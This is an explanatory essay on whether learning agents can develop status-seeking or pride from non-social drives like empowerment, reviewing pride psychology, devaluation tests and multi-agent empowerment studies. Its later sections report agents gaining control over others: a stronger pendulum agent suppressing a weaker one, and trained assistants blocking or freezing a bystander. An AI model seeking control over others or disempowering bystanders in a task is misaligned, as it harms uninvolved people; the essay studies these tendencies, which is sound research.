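# Can Status-Seeking and Pride Emerge in Learning Agents from Intrinsic Drives?

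## What status-seeking and pride are, and what counts as their emergence

Status is standing that brings deference, attention or influence within a group, and status-seeking is behaviour aimed at gaining or keeping it. Pride is the pleasure people take in having done or being something that others value. Researchers have found status differences and pride in every human society they have studied. They still disagree over whether people want status for its own sake or only as a means to other things they want.

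A similar question arises for artificial learning agents, which are programs that get better at something by trial and error. A programmer could give an agent a motive to raise its rank. The harder case is an agent that has no such built-in motive but comes to seek rank anyway, or to respond to its own acts somewhat as a proud person does, because of its general drives and how other agents react to it. Whether this has happened in a given experiment depends a good deal on how one defines it, since a group of agents can form a stable rank order without any of them seeking rank.

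### Reward, value and policy

Most of the agents discussed here learn by reinforcement learning, the subject of Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The agent observes its situation, acts, and receives a number called the reward. The reward function is the rule that produces this number, and the policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward over time, $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$, where $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count somewhat less.

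Many agents also learn values. The value of a situation, $V(s)$, is the agent's estimate of how much reward will follow from it. After each step, a common rule corrects the estimate a little:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,]$$

Here $s'$ is the next situation and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The term $\gamma V(s')$ carries value backwards from a reward to whatever usually comes before it. Suppose the reward function gives one point for eating a fruit and nothing for anything else. With $\gamma = 0.9$, standing in front of the fruit gains a value of 1, the situation one step earlier 0.9, and the one before that 0.81. If this agent usually reaches the fruit because other agents step aside, their stepping aside gains value too, even though the reward function gives no points for deference. If the fruit stops coming, the same rule gradually lowers these learned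 values.

Task reward measures success at a job the designer set, such as gathering fruit or winning games. Intrinsic reward comes from the agent's relation to its surroundings, such as how new they are to it or how much control or influence it has. One example is empowerment, which is roughly the amount of control an agent keeps over its own future. An innate drive is any term in the reward function that evolution or a programmer fixed before learning began, so curiosity and empowerment are also innate drives, though not social ones. Saying that an agent "wants" something describes what its behaviour aims at and implies nothing about feelings.

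### Dominance and prestige

Henrich and Gil-White (2001), in *The evolution of prestige*, distinguished dominance, which is status held by force or threat, from prestige, which is status that others freely give to someone they admire. They explained prestige as a result of learning. People who want to pick up a skill gain by staying close to someone who has it, and they defer to that person in return for access. Once many people do this, newcomers can decide whom to copy by looking at who defers to whom, and those who are generally popular attract still more followers. Cheng, in *Dominance, prestige, and leveling*, describes how the prestigious person may in return pass on knowledge, get the group to cooperate or contribute to joint work.

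Among other apes, rank goes mainly to those who can frighten the most rivals. Durkee, Lukaszewski and Buss (2019), in *Pride and shame*, argue that coalitions changed this among humans. People band together easily enough to bring down a bully, so a would-be leader has to offer some service in return for status. But Zeng, Cheng and Henrich, in *Dominance in Humans*, point to growing evidence that dominance still matters in human groups and works separately from prestige.

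In *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?*, Anderson, Hildreth and Howland (2015) use "status" to mean respect, admiration and voluntary deference. They exclude dominance, so their findings are about prestige in the sense above. They add that deference depends on how valuable people *think* someone is. A confident person with no particular skill can therefore receive it, and anyone who seeks prestige can try either to be useful or to look useful.

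Dominance requires only that artificial agents can hurt or obstruct one another and learn from the experience, whereas prestige requires that they benefit from others' skill or help and can judge, rightly or wrongly, who can offer it.

### Two accounts of pride

Psychologists class pride with shame and guilt as a self-conscious emotion, one that requires a judgement about oneself. *Pride* (Tracy, Mercadante and Hohm, 2023) compares someone who wins the lottery with someone who wins a race. Both may be overjoyed, but normally only the runner is proud.

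Jessica Tracy and Richard Robins had earlier divided pride into authentic pride, which goes with feeling accomplished and confident, and hubristic pride, which goes with arrogance and conceit. The words people list when asked about pride fall into these two clusters, and so do people's ratings of how they feel when proud. The ratings split the same way in samples from China and South Korea. Tracy and colleagues connect authentic pride with prestige and hubristic pride with dominance. The causes of each form are less certain. The proposal was that people feel authentic pride when they credit their effort ("I won because I practiced") and hubristic pride when they credit what they are ("I won because I'm great"), but one set of studies failed to reproduce that pattern.

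A second account, from Daniel Sznycer, Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and their co-workers, ties pride more tightly to the audience. An act can pay off directly, as when a hunter gets meat, and it can also pay off because others think more of the hunter afterwards. To choose well, a person has to add the two:

$$\text{worth of an act} = \text{direct payoff} + \text{payoff from others' higher regard}$$

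A person can often see the direct payoff of an act, but has to estimate how much others will value it before acting. On this theory, anticipated pride is that estimate. In an interview with Estrada (2018), *The Value of Pride*, Sznycer called it "an internal reward that draws us towards such acts". This nearly describes a term in a reward function, which makes the theory unusually easy to apply to learning agents. The theory also covers pride felt in private, since the estimate has to be available when nobody is watching. From here on, pride means a rewarding response to oneself or one's act as something others value or would value.

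The theory predicts that the more an audience would value an act, the more pride people expect to feel about it. *Cross-cultural regularities in the cognitive architecture of pride* (Sznycer, Al-Shawaf and colleagues, 2017) tested this in 16 countries with 25 short scenarios about traits and deeds, such as being trustworthy, having many skills, or beating someone in a fight. One group in each country rated how positively they would view a person of their own sex and age in each scenario, and a separate group rated how proud they would be if the scenario described them. After attention checks, 1,348 people remained. Within countries, the mean correlation between the scenarios' average valuation and pride ratings was 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect match, and no country fell below 0.72. Pride ratings in one country also correlated with valuations in the other countries, at 0.75 on average.

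These countries share a lot of media and perhaps a lot of values, so Sznycer, Xygalatas and colleagues (2018) repeated the exercise in *Invariances in the architecture of pride across small-scale societies*. They used ten scenarios with 567 people in ten small communities, including forager-horticulturalists in Nicaragua and herders in Tuva. The mean correlation within communities was 0.66, with a range from 0.36 to 0.92. Only six of the ten correlations reached the usual threshold for statistical significance, which is not surprising with ten data points each. Across communities the mean correlation was 0.29, and some pairs of communities had strongly negative correlations.

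The basic result seems to hold up. In a preregistered replication with 81 students in Hawaii, *Do pride and shame track the evaluative psychology of audiences?* (Cohen, Chun and Sznycer, 2020) found a correlation of 0.90 between how well the students would think of someone else for a trait or act and how proud they would expect to feel of it themselves. On scales from 1 to 7, trustworthiness scored 6.74 for good opinion and 6.15 for pride. Knocking out an opponent in public scored 3.14 and 3.77, so people expected to be somewhat prouder of it than others would be impressed. Durkee and colleagues tested status in particular. They had 2,751 people in 14 countries rate how far each of 240 characteristics raises or lowers a person's status, and compared these ratings with the pride or shame that Americans expected to feel. The correlations ranged from 0.74 to 0.98 in absolute value.

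The match between pride and the audience's valuation is less specific to pride than the 2017 paper's summary suggests. In a follow-up in the United States and India, happiness tracked the audience's valuation nearly as well as pride did (0.72 against 0.81 in the United States, 0.76 against 0.77 in India). With the other emotions held constant, pride still predicted valuation in both countries, and in India so did happiness.

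The larger caution is that people may learn the match between pride and what audiences value. Sznycer and his co-workers take the match as evidence of an evolved system, mainly because it appears in such different places. But a child whom adults praise for generosity and ignore for being tall would grow up with much the same ratings, and people everywhere have reason to like a trustworthy neighbour, so agreement between countries does not rule out learning. When Sznycer and colleagues picked scenarios on which American and Indian audiences disagreed, pride no longer followed the foreign audience. The theory allows for this because it lets people pick up local values, but a theory on which people learn all their values would allow for it too. People blind from birth make the typical pride display, with its raised head and expanded posture, and they cannot have copied it by sight. This is decent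 evidence that the posture is evolved, but it leaves open whether the motive is.

### Is the desire for status basic?

Anderson and colleagues reviewed the evidence that people want status for its own sake. They drew four requirements for a fundamental motive from earlier theories. Satisfying the motive must affect long-term well-being and health, not just mood. It must drive many kinds of behaviour in many settings. People must pursue it as an end, not because it serves another motive. And it must show up across cultures, ages, sexes and personalities.

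Some strong evidence links status to well-being. In one group of studies of friendship groups, workplaces and neighbourhoods, a person's status among peers predicted well-being with an average standardised coefficient of 0.45. Business students whose status rose when they moved from school to a job became happier, and those whose status fell became less happy. In a survey of more than 60,000 people in 123 countries, feeling respected predicted long-term positive and negative feelings better than meeting any other need the survey measured.

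The third requirement matters most for learning agents, but the evidence for it is weaker. Several psychologists hold that people seek status only in order to belong. Anderson and colleagues answer that status predicts well-being even after controlling for how accepted people feel. They also cite an experiment that changed how high in status people felt by asking them to imagine interacting with someone who had either a lot of respect and influence or very little. Those made to feel higher in status reported greater well-being, though the exercise didn't change how accepted they felt. This is evidence against belonging as the only motive, but it is little evidence against other motives, since high status also brings influence, privileges and priority access to scarce resources. Anderson and colleagues themselves argue that these rewards would lead us to expect a strong status motive in people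 even if evolution had supplied none. A motive learned in that way would have begun as a means to something else, and a correlation with happiness cannot show whether people later came to want status for its own sake.

### Four meanings of "emergence"

Picture four agents that share an orchard. Their reward function gives a point for each fruit eaten. One of them has a display, say a flashing light, and when it flashes the others step aside and let it eat first. An observer who reports that "status-seeking emerged" in the orchard could mean any of these things:

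- **A rank order.** The same agent always eats first and the same one last. Differences in speed could produce this by themselves.
- **A habit of seeking rank.** The agent flashes its light whenever others are near, because flashing has paid in the past. It makes no prediction about what flashing will bring today.
- **Rank as a means.** The agent predicts that the others will step aside and that this will get it fruit. If fruit were lying everywhere it would not bother.
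- **Rank as an end.** The agent goes on getting others to step aside when this brings it nothing at all.

How surprising any of these would be depends on what the programmer chose to reward. If the programmer rewards rank, say with a point for every agent that steps aside, an agent that seeks rank as an end has only learned what it was meant to learn. If the programmer rewards approval, rank-seeking and pride could still develop from that reward, but the reward is already social. An example is Steven Byrnes's proposed Approval Reward, an innate reward for sensing that someone you like or admire thinks well of you. The programmer could also reward neither rank nor approval, as in the orchard, where agents get reward only for fruit, or in a world where they get it for novelty or control.

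The most striking result would be an agent that had neither reward but still sought rank as an end, and the update rule above makes it hard to see how one could arise. Under that rule, any value that rank gains from leading to fruit disappears once the fruit is gone. Replacing fruit with empowerment does not obviously help, since rank would then be a means to control. Internalisation, the process by which an agent comes to produce for itself a reward first given by others, might help. Much of the dispute is about whether that can happen without some built-in social reward to start it.

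### The devaluation test and the extinction test

Psychologists distinguish habits from goal-directed actions by making the goal less desirable. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* describes the standard experiment. Rodents learn to press a lever for food. The experimenters then put half of them off the food, away from the lever, by letting them eat their fill or by making it aversive. When the animals return to the lever, it no longer delivers food. Moderately trained animals that no longer want the food press less, but those with very long training press about as much as before.

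In the orchard, the devaluation test makes status useless after training and checks whether the agent still pursues it before it can relearn. The experimenter feeds the agent elsewhere until further fruit earns no reward, makes sure the agent has that information, switches learning off and returns it to the others, who still step aside when it flashes. A planning agent that sought rank as a means works out that their stepping aside leads to fruit, which no longer earns reward, and stops pursuing rank at once. An agent acting from habit continues because its stored value for that action has not been updated. An agent for which rank is an end also continues, so the two behave alike up to this point.

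Switching learning back on distinguishes the two cases. If the display is only a habit, each repetition now brings no reward and shrinks the stored value behind the habit by the fraction $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, less than a tenth of that value remains after 22 displays. An agent that gets reward from the deference itself has no reason to stop.

The extinction test removes the deference as well. The other agents no longer step aside or respond at all, learning continues, and the experimenter watches whether the display fades. A habit fades, and so does the display of an agent with a built-in reward for deference, because it no longer receives deference. Only an agent that produces the reward itself should keep displaying. (Animal researchers also use "extinction" for withholding food in the devaluation test, but they keep that phase short so that the animals learn little from it.)

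| Why the agent displays | Status useless, learning off | Status useless, learning on | No response from others, learning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a means, by planning | Stops | Stays stopped | Fades |
| Out of habit | Continues | Fades | Fades |
| As an end, rewarded by others' deference | Continues | Continues | Fades |
| As an end, rewarded by the agent itself | Continues | Continues | Continues |

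The entry in the bottom right cell is conditional. If the agent's reward depends on its own estimate of what others value, and it keeps updating that estimate when they don't respond, its pride will also fade, but more slowly.

Real tests are harder to interpret than the table. Long training does not always produce a habit. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats with at least 100 training sessions still pressed less for alcohol when they had just had some. Incomplete devaluation is another problem. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, warn that if the outcome keeps some of its value, researchers will mistake goal-directed actions for habits. In the orchard, an agent that could still use a little more fruit would look as though it valued rank for itself.

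Researchers have already run this test on software, using a place as the goal instead of status. In *Synergizing habits and goals with variational Bayes*, an artificial agent learned to head for the left of two exits, and the experimenters then switched its goal to the right exit. Agents trained for 40,000 or 80,000 steps before the switch changed their behaviour markedly on their first attempts, while those trained for up to 320,000 steps were more likely to continue as before. These agents received the new goal as an input. Many trained networks have no input to indicate that a reward has lost its value, and with learning switched off, such a network will behave the same way however the experimenter changes the value of the fruit.

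## How maximising control over one's own future can lead to dominance

Empowerment measures how much control an agent has over what it will observe later. In *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) proposed it as a general-purpose reward that would suit any agent in any surroundings. Their first examples were sugar for a bacterium, money for a person and social status for a chimpanzee, all of which bring options. A well-fed bacterium lives longer and can reach more places, a person with money can do more, and a high-ranking chimpanzee has more choice of mates. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, their companion paper from the same year, turns this into the rule of thumb that an agent that doesn't know what to do should choose whatever leads to more status, power, money and control.

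If they are right, an agent needs no social reward to start seeking rank, because rank is a means to control. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2019) write in *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* that empowerment can explain why animals try to dominate their pack and why people want status. Jacob Cannell has also claimed that the human drive for status derives from empowerment. But the experiments in the 2005 papers involve a single agent in a grid world, and the survey includes no new test of the idea.

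### Measuring control in bits

An agent that can do a hundred things but always observes the same result has no control. If it can reliably bring about either of two results that it can tell apart, it has two futures to choose from. Counting these futures measures its control when each action has one certain result. When chance plays a part, the measure must also account for results that the agent can only make more likely.

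Klyubin and colleagues did this with information theory, which Claude Shannon developed to measure how much a message can carry over a noisy line. They treated the agent's actions as the message and its own later observations as what arrives at the other end. Empowerment is the capacity of that line:

$$\mathfrak{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S' \mid s)$$

Here $s$ is the present situation, $A$ is the sequence of the agent's next $n$ actions, and $S'$ is what the agent observes after the last of them. The function $p(a)$ gives the probability with which the agent picks each possible sequence. $I$ is the mutual information, which is the difference between two uncertainties:

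$$I(A; S' \mid s) = H(S' \mid s) - H(S' \mid A, s)$$

The first term is the uncertainty about the later observation when the agent's actions are unknown, and the second is the uncertainty that remains once they are known. Uncertainty is the Shannon entropy, $H(X) = -\sum p(x) \log_2 p(x)$, in bits. The first term is large if the agent can bring about many different results, and the second is small if each action has a predictable result.

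The maximum over $p(a)$ means that empowerment measures what the agent *could* do. An agent that maximises empowerment compares the situations it could move into and heads for the ones where it would have more options. It doesn't spend its time trying out all those options, and it may never use them.

When every action sequence has one certain result, the second term is zero and empowerment is $\log_2$ of the number of results the agent can tell apart. An agent that can step in four directions or stay put on an open grid can reach 5 cells in one step, 13 in two and 61 in five, so its five-step empowerment is $\log_2 61$, or about 5.93 bits.

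Klyubin and colleagues then put a box on the grid. A box that the agent cannot move blocks some of its paths and lowers empowerment nearby to as little as 5.86 bits. A box that the agent can push raises empowerment to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent can control the box's position as well as its own. If the agent can push the box but cannot see it, empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere, the same as with no box. Another agent that moves when told to would be a bit like the box that can be pushed.

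### The behavioural empowerment hypothesis

In *Empowerment*, an introduction to the subject, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) set out the behavioural empowerment hypothesis, which motivates much of this work. It holds that evolution has shaped living things to act "as if they were maximising their empowerment" when they have no particular goal to pursue. They argue that natural selection provides little feedback, since an animal that makes a fatal mistake learns nothing from it, and that evolution cannot prepare a species for every situation one by one. A general sense of which situations leave an animal well prepared would help almost everywhere, and would keep working when the species grew a new limb or moved to a new habitat.

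In the weak version of the hypothesis, the one proposed for animals, an organism behaves "as if" it were maximising its empowerment, but may use any rough substitute that leads to similar behaviour. In the strong version, the organism actually computes its empowerment. A programmer can make the strong version true of an artificial agent by using empowerment as its reward function.

Salge and colleagues don't regard the hypothesis as established. They suggest testing it by checking whether the situations people prefer have high empowerment. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) cites some evidence of this sort: people doing a control task associated low empowerment with frustration and did better when their empowerment was high. That fits the hypothesis, but people might also have been frustrated because they wanted to do well and low empowerment made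 the task harder.

### What a follower is worth

The numbers in this example are an illustration and don't come from an experiment. Suppose an agent has four moves, which lead to four places it can tell apart. Its empowerment is $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. Now add a follower who can open or shut a gate. The agent can ask for either while making its own move, and it can see what happens to the gate. The follower does as asked with probability $p$ and otherwise does the opposite. This adds

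$$1 - H(p), \quad \text{where } H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p) \log_2 (1-p)$$

| Probability that the follower does as asked | Bits added |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 |
| 1.0 | 1 |

A follower who obeys six times out of ten adds almost nothing to an agent's empowerment, and one who obeys nine times out of ten adds about half as much as a perfectly obedient one. Ten independent followers, each with a separate gate, add 0.3 bits to the agent's own 2 at the lower rate and 5.3 bits at the higher one. An agent that maximises empowerment therefore has good reason to seek deference and to make its existing followers more reliable. The calculation is the same whether they obey out of fear or admiration, so the same drive could push an agent towards either dominance or prestige, depending on which is easier to get.

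The followers have to be able to do different things. If the agent can give only one yes/no order, such as to cheer or fall silent, and all ten carry it out together, they add at most 1 bit, the same as one follower who always obeys. A larger crowd would not raise this limit.

The table's top row shows that a follower who does the opposite of what he is told nine times out of ten adds as much empowerment as one who obeys nine times out of ten, because the agent can ask for the opposite of what it wants. For the same reason, reliable contempt would be as useful to the agent as reliable respect. An audience that applauds whatever the agent does adds no empowerment, because the agent's actions don't affect the applause. Empowerment can therefore explain why an agent would want to control other people, but cannot by itself explain why the agent would want them to like or admire it. This is a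 serious gap in an explanation of pride, which depends on others valuing what one does.

An agent that maximises empowerment also complicates the devaluation test. In the orchard example, the others step aside when one agent flashes its light. If the experimenter makes the fruit worthless, the agent still has a reason to stay where its light works, because it can see the others step aside in response. Klyubin and colleagues similarly point out that, for an agent alone in the dark, being able to produce a flash and see it adds to its empowerment whether or not the flash is useful. An experimenter who devalued only the fruit could therefore easily conclude, wrongly, that the agent wanted rank as an end.

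To test whether an agent wants deference for its own sake or for the control it brings, the experimenter has to stop deference from adding control. One way is to have the others step aside at fixed times, whatever the agent does. They still defer to it, but apart from the extra room this leaves, their deference adds nothing to its empowerment. An agent that wanted deference for its own sake would still be satisfied. Another way is to give the agent direct control of everything its followers can do for it, which makes them redundant. Salge and colleagues describe an extreme case, the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods": if an agent can reach every state from every other, its empowerment is the same everywhere and no longer gives it a reason to prefer one place to another. For an agent driven by empowerment, status is a means to control over its own future, which is a much broader end than getting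 fruit.

### More control without more power

In everyday life people mostly want control because it gets them things. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, compare empowerment with a measure of power that does depend on getting things. It takes a list of goals that a person might have and asks, for each one, how likely the person would be to reach it if they tried. Individual power combines these probabilities into a single number:

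$$\text{power} = \log_2 \sum_g C_g^{\,\zeta}$$

$C_g$ is the probability of reaching goal $g$, discounted if necessary for the time it takes. The exponent $\zeta \geq 1$ determines how much more a few near-certain goals count than many uncertain ones.

They prove that power of this kind guarantees a certain amount of empowerment, provided no single course of events satisfies two of the goals. This is because a person who can reach many different goals must be able to steer the world into many different states. But a person can also have high empowerment and little of this power. In one of their examples, a person has four possible goals and three time steps, and an assistant decides which of two sets of controls will work. The first set is seven switches that have no bearing on any of the goals. The person can flip one switch or none at each step, so they have eight options, or 3 bits, per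 step and 9 bits in total. The second set lets the person reach any of the four goals, but it allows only 13 courses of events (four goals with three arrival times each, or no arrival at all), or 3.70 bits. An assistant that maximised the person's empowerment would therefore give them the useless switches.

An agent choosing its own followers can likewise gain more empowerment from a group that performs elaborate but pointless manoeuvres on command than from one person who fetches whatever the agent needs. If artificial agents did seek rank because it increased their empowerment, some might end up with a kind of status that does little for their other goals.

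A second result resembles the case of the follower who does the opposite. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues imagine controls that, 90% of the time, bring about whichever of two goals a person pursues. They then swap the outcomes, so that pursuing one goal delivers the other. The person's chance of success falls from 0.9 to zero, but someone watching from outside still learns 0.9 bits about which goal the person was pursuing. The theorem is about this observer's information, which they call goal revelation. The person in it doesn't change their behaviour after the swap, whereas the agent with the contrary follower notices the pattern and uses it to its advantage.

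These are worst cases. In simulations of 1,000 random one-step environments with 50 states each, states with higher empowerment tended to score higher on the measure based on reaching goals, with an average rank correlation of 0.58. Every outcome was somebody's possible goal, so no state could gain empowerment through control over irrelevant outcomes. Still, the state with the most empowerment was also the best for goal revelation only 58% of the time. Control seems to be little more than a reasonable stand-in for power under favourable conditions.

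### When other agents want control too

When several agents share a space and each tries to maximise its empowerment, or keep its own options open, what one does affects what the others can do. Salge and colleagues summarise work by Philippe Capdepuy, who found that the outcome depends heavily on the setting. In some settings, one agent can gain empowerment only if another loses it. In others, all the agents do well even though each is selfish, and in others still they settle into more complicated equilibria.

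Other agents can also get in the way unintentionally. *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise* reports that interacting with another agent lowers an agent's empowerment if it cannot predict the other's behaviour accurately. Simulated agents that maximised their empowerment avoided collisions for this reason alone. In the gate example, a follower who obeyed half the time neither raised nor lowered the agent's empowerment, since the agent could still move as it liked. A neighbour who might blunder into the agent's path does lower it. The agent can keep away from such a neighbour or, if it is strong enough, restrict the neighbour's movements.

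Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, provide the clearest case of an agent doing the latter. They borrowed a model from radio engineering, the interference channel, in which several pairs of senders and receivers share the same frequencies. Each agent "sends" its actions to its own future, and the other agents' actions arrive there as interference. At every time step, the method goes through four stages:

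1. It works out what would happen over the next stretch of time if nobody acted, and how much a small push from each agent at each moment would change every agent's future.
2. Each agent gets a limited budget of power to spread over its possible pushes. To find the best spread, the method uses an algorithm called water-filling. Picture a basin with an uneven floor, which is deepest where the agent's pushes show up most clearly above the noise. The power is poured in like water, so it collects in the deep parts first.
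3. One agent's pushes are another's interference, so each choice changes what is best for the others. The method goes round the agents again and again, refilling each basin in turn, until the choices stop changing. At that point no agent could raise its own empowerment by changing its spread alone, which makes the result a Nash equilibrium.
4. Each agent then takes the real action that most increases its empowerment at the next step, on the assumption that the others do nothing.

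If an agent senses only a single number, such as its own angle, its empowerment comes down to

$$\mathfrak{E} = \tfrac{1}{2} \ln\left(1 + \frac{\text{signal}}{\text{noise} + \text{interference}}\right)$$

where the signal is the strength of the agent's own effect on that number. The natural logarithm gives the answer in nats, each of which is about 1.44 bits. To take some made-up values, a signal eight times as strong as the noise gives 1.10 nats without interference. If a neighbour adds interference three times as strong as the noise, the figure is halved to 0.55. An agent can thus gain by increasing its own effect or by getting into a position where the neighbour's actions matter less.

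### Two pendulums joined by a tendon

Shah and colleagues first tried this on two pendulums whose tips are connected by an elastic tendon. Each agent senses only its own pendulum's angle and can twist only its own hinge. Being upright gives an agent more options, because a small push can then send its pendulum either way. The researchers varied the maximum torque (twisting force) available to each agent and recorded which pendulums ended up within one radian (about 57 degrees) of upright. The agents looked 1.3 seconds ahead.

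When each agent maximised its own empowerment, the outcome depended on how their strengths compared:

- **One agent much stronger.** The stronger agent tended to swing up and stay there, while it held the weaker one back through the tendon.
- **Both of similar strength.** The two could end up upright together. Both then had high empowerment, but generally less than a dominant agent had when it was much the stronger.
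- **Both weak.** Neither got up. No agent reached upright with less than about 0.5 units of torque.

The reward function contains nothing about the other agent, so this is an example of dominance arising from a drive that isn't social. The stronger agent restrains the weaker one because the weaker one's movements interfere with the stronger one's control. Two equal agents have lower empowerment, which also suggests that an agent able to weaken its rival or strengthen itself would often have a reason to do so. The experiment did not test this, because the agents could not change their torque limits.

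The researchers then had the right agent maximise the left agent's empowerment instead of its own, while the left agent still maximised its own. The left pendulum got upright over a much larger range of torques, including some at which it could not have righted itself when each agent maximised its own empowerment. The stronger the right agent was, the weaker the left one could be and still get up. The right agent had in effect become a very good follower, but only because the researchers had given it that objective, and no agent in the experiment found a way to recruit a helper.

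This result lacks several features that status would require. The agents calculate their actions from equations of motion they already have and don't learn, and Shah and colleagues leave training with this objective to future work. The agents also have no memory of each other. Only the pendulums' current positions and speeds carry over from one moment to the next, so an agent gains no reputation from having been on top. Neither agent can recognise a superior. An animal that has learned who usually wins can give way before anyone uses force, but the weaker pendulum keeps trying to get up while the tendon holds it down. The agents also give each other no social feedback, because they interact only through a physical pull. Of the four meanings of emergence set out earlier, this result comes closest to a rank order, and with two agents it is about the simplest one possible.

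### A flock without leaders

The second experiment simulated a flock of 125 agents. It started from the Vicsek model, a standard physics model in which each agent moves at constant speed and turns towards the average direction of its neighbours. Under these rules alone, such a flock soon moves in one direction. Shah and colleagues gave each agent some control over its turning and had it sense its own heading.

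In the ordinary flock, the agents' average empowerment fell steadily as they lined up. It stayed much higher when each agent maximised its own empowerment. The standard measure of alignment, which runs from 0 (no common direction) to 1 (all agents moving the same way), approached 1 in the ordinary flock and stayed near 0 in the empowerment-maximising flock. The agents in the second flock still gathered into a band, which divided into two streams moving in opposite directions.

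No agent came to lead or dominate the others. They all had the same abilities and none could restrain another, so the drive that produced dominance between unequal pendulums produced a kind of persistent independence here. Hierarchy seems to require both a difference in strength and a connection strong enough for one agent to restrain another.

The researchers appointed a leader in a flock of 100 agents by having one agent maximise its own empowerment and the other 99 maximise that agent's empowerment too. The 99 lined up with each other, giving up their own freedom of direction, and the leader moved against them. This is an unusual form of leadership because the others don't follow the leader, but make it possible for the leader to behave differently from them.

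The results also depend on what the agents can sense. Shah and colleagues contrast their flock with one by Henry Charlesworth and Matthew Turner, whose agents tried to keep as many different views of their surroundings open to them as possible. That is a very similar drive, but those agents stayed together and flew in the same direction. The agents in Shah's experiments sensed only their own angle or heading, so another agent's behaviour mattered to them only through its effect on that. If an agent could also see how others respond to it, their responses would become one more thing to control, as in the gate example. (The social influence reward pays an agent directly for changing what others do, which is a different objective.)

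### Taking control from a bystander

The pendulum experiment did not involve learning. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained agents by reinforcement learning and measured what happened to the empowerment of a bystander whom the reward function left out. In five-by-five grids with walls and boxes, a user and the bystander each walk to a goal, which then reappears somewhere else. An assistant moves the boxes, and its reward is the user's empowerment over the next three steps.

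They used a slightly different quantity from the one defined above, which they call effective empowerment. It leaves out the maximum and measures the information that an agent's actions carry when everyone behaves as they actually do. The bystander's loss is the difference between its total empowerment with an assistant that acts at random and its total with the trained one:

$$D_B = J_B(\text{random assistant}) - J_B(\text{trained assistant})$$

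$J_B$ adds up the bystander's empowerment over an episode. If $D_B$ is greater than zero, the assistant has disempowered the bystander. Yang and colleagues prove that this must happen if the assistant's actions help the user and hurt the bystander so often that the harm outweighs anything the bystander gains the rest of the time.

The researchers generated 100 random layouts for each of four kinds of assistant. For comparison, they also trained assistants to infer the user's goal and help the user reach it.

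| What the assistant can do | Bystander disempowered, assistant maximises user's empowerment | Bystander disempowered, assistant infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Most of these numbers are less alarming than they look. Any loss counts under the definition, however small, so an assistant that was as likely to help the bystander as to hurt it would score about 50%. Losses are also measured against what would happen with a random assistant. In one layout, the bystander starts out trapped in a corner behind a box. The trained assistant leaves the box there because moving it does nothing for the user, while a random assistant sometimes moves it by accident. The bystander counts as worse off with the trained assistant only because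 a random one would sometimes have freed it.

The 96% arose differently, from assistants that had inferred the user's goal and repeatedly froze the bystander when it tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that these assistants treated the bystander's movements as noise and froze it to remove that noise. The stronger pendulum does something similar to the weaker one, but here assistants driven by empowerment froze the bystander much less, at 27%. According to the researchers, the empowerment calculation assumed that the bystander would move at random, so the assistant had already allowed for its movements and had little to gain by stopping them. How much an agent gains by restricting others therefore depends on how it expects them to behave, as well as on whether it is rewarded for control.

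Assistants also interfered in more mundane ways. Those that could push boxes but not pull them sometimes stood on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode. Those that could also pull boxes sometimes built a narrow passage out of them and stood in it. In both cases the assistant took control away from the bystander, although it was not rewarded for doing so and had no information about the bystander's goal. The user came out ahead of the bystander, but neither had sought a higher position. The bystander followed a fixed policy, so it could not learn to give way or fight back.

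Yang and colleagues also tried rewarding the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They looked at 106 layouts in which an assistant working only for the user had disempowered the bystander. With the new reward, the bystander's empowerment went up in 52% of them and showed no significant change in the rest. The user reached fewer goals as a result.

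## Whether curiosity and influence rewards draw agents to one another

An agent can seek standing with others only if they matter to it. The pendulums in the experiment by Shah and colleagues affected each other only because a tendon joined them. Most social animals aren't physically joined, so something else has to bring them into contact and keep them there. Curiosity might do it, since other agents are often hard to predict. A reward for influencing others might do it more directly, but such a reward already looks much more like status-seeking than curiosity does.

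### A reward for changing what others do

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded agents for affecting one another's actions. The calculation is counterfactual. It compares what another agent is likely to do now with what that agent would have been likely to do if the first had acted differently. For agent $k$, the influence reward is

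$$c_k = \sum_{j \neq k} D_{KL}\big[\, p(a_j \mid a_k, s_j) \,\big\|\, p(a_j \mid s_j) \,\big]$$

The first distribution gives the probability of each action $a_j$ that agent $j$ might take, given its situation $s_j$ and what $k$ has just done. The second is an average of $j$'s probabilities over all the actions $k$ could have taken, weighted by how likely $k$ was to take each. It describes how $j$ would behave if it took no account of $k$. $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are:

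$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log_2 \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that $j$ heads for an apple patch 90% of the time when $k$ has moved towards it and 10% of the time when $k$ has stayed put, and that $k$ does each half the time. On average $j$ heads there 50% of the time, so $k$ receives a reward of 0.53 bits whether it moves or stays. A follower who obeys nine times out of ten adds the same amount to an agent's empowerment. Neither amount would change if the responses were reversed, so that $j$ usually headed for the patch when $k$ stayed put and usually didn't when $k$ moved towards it.

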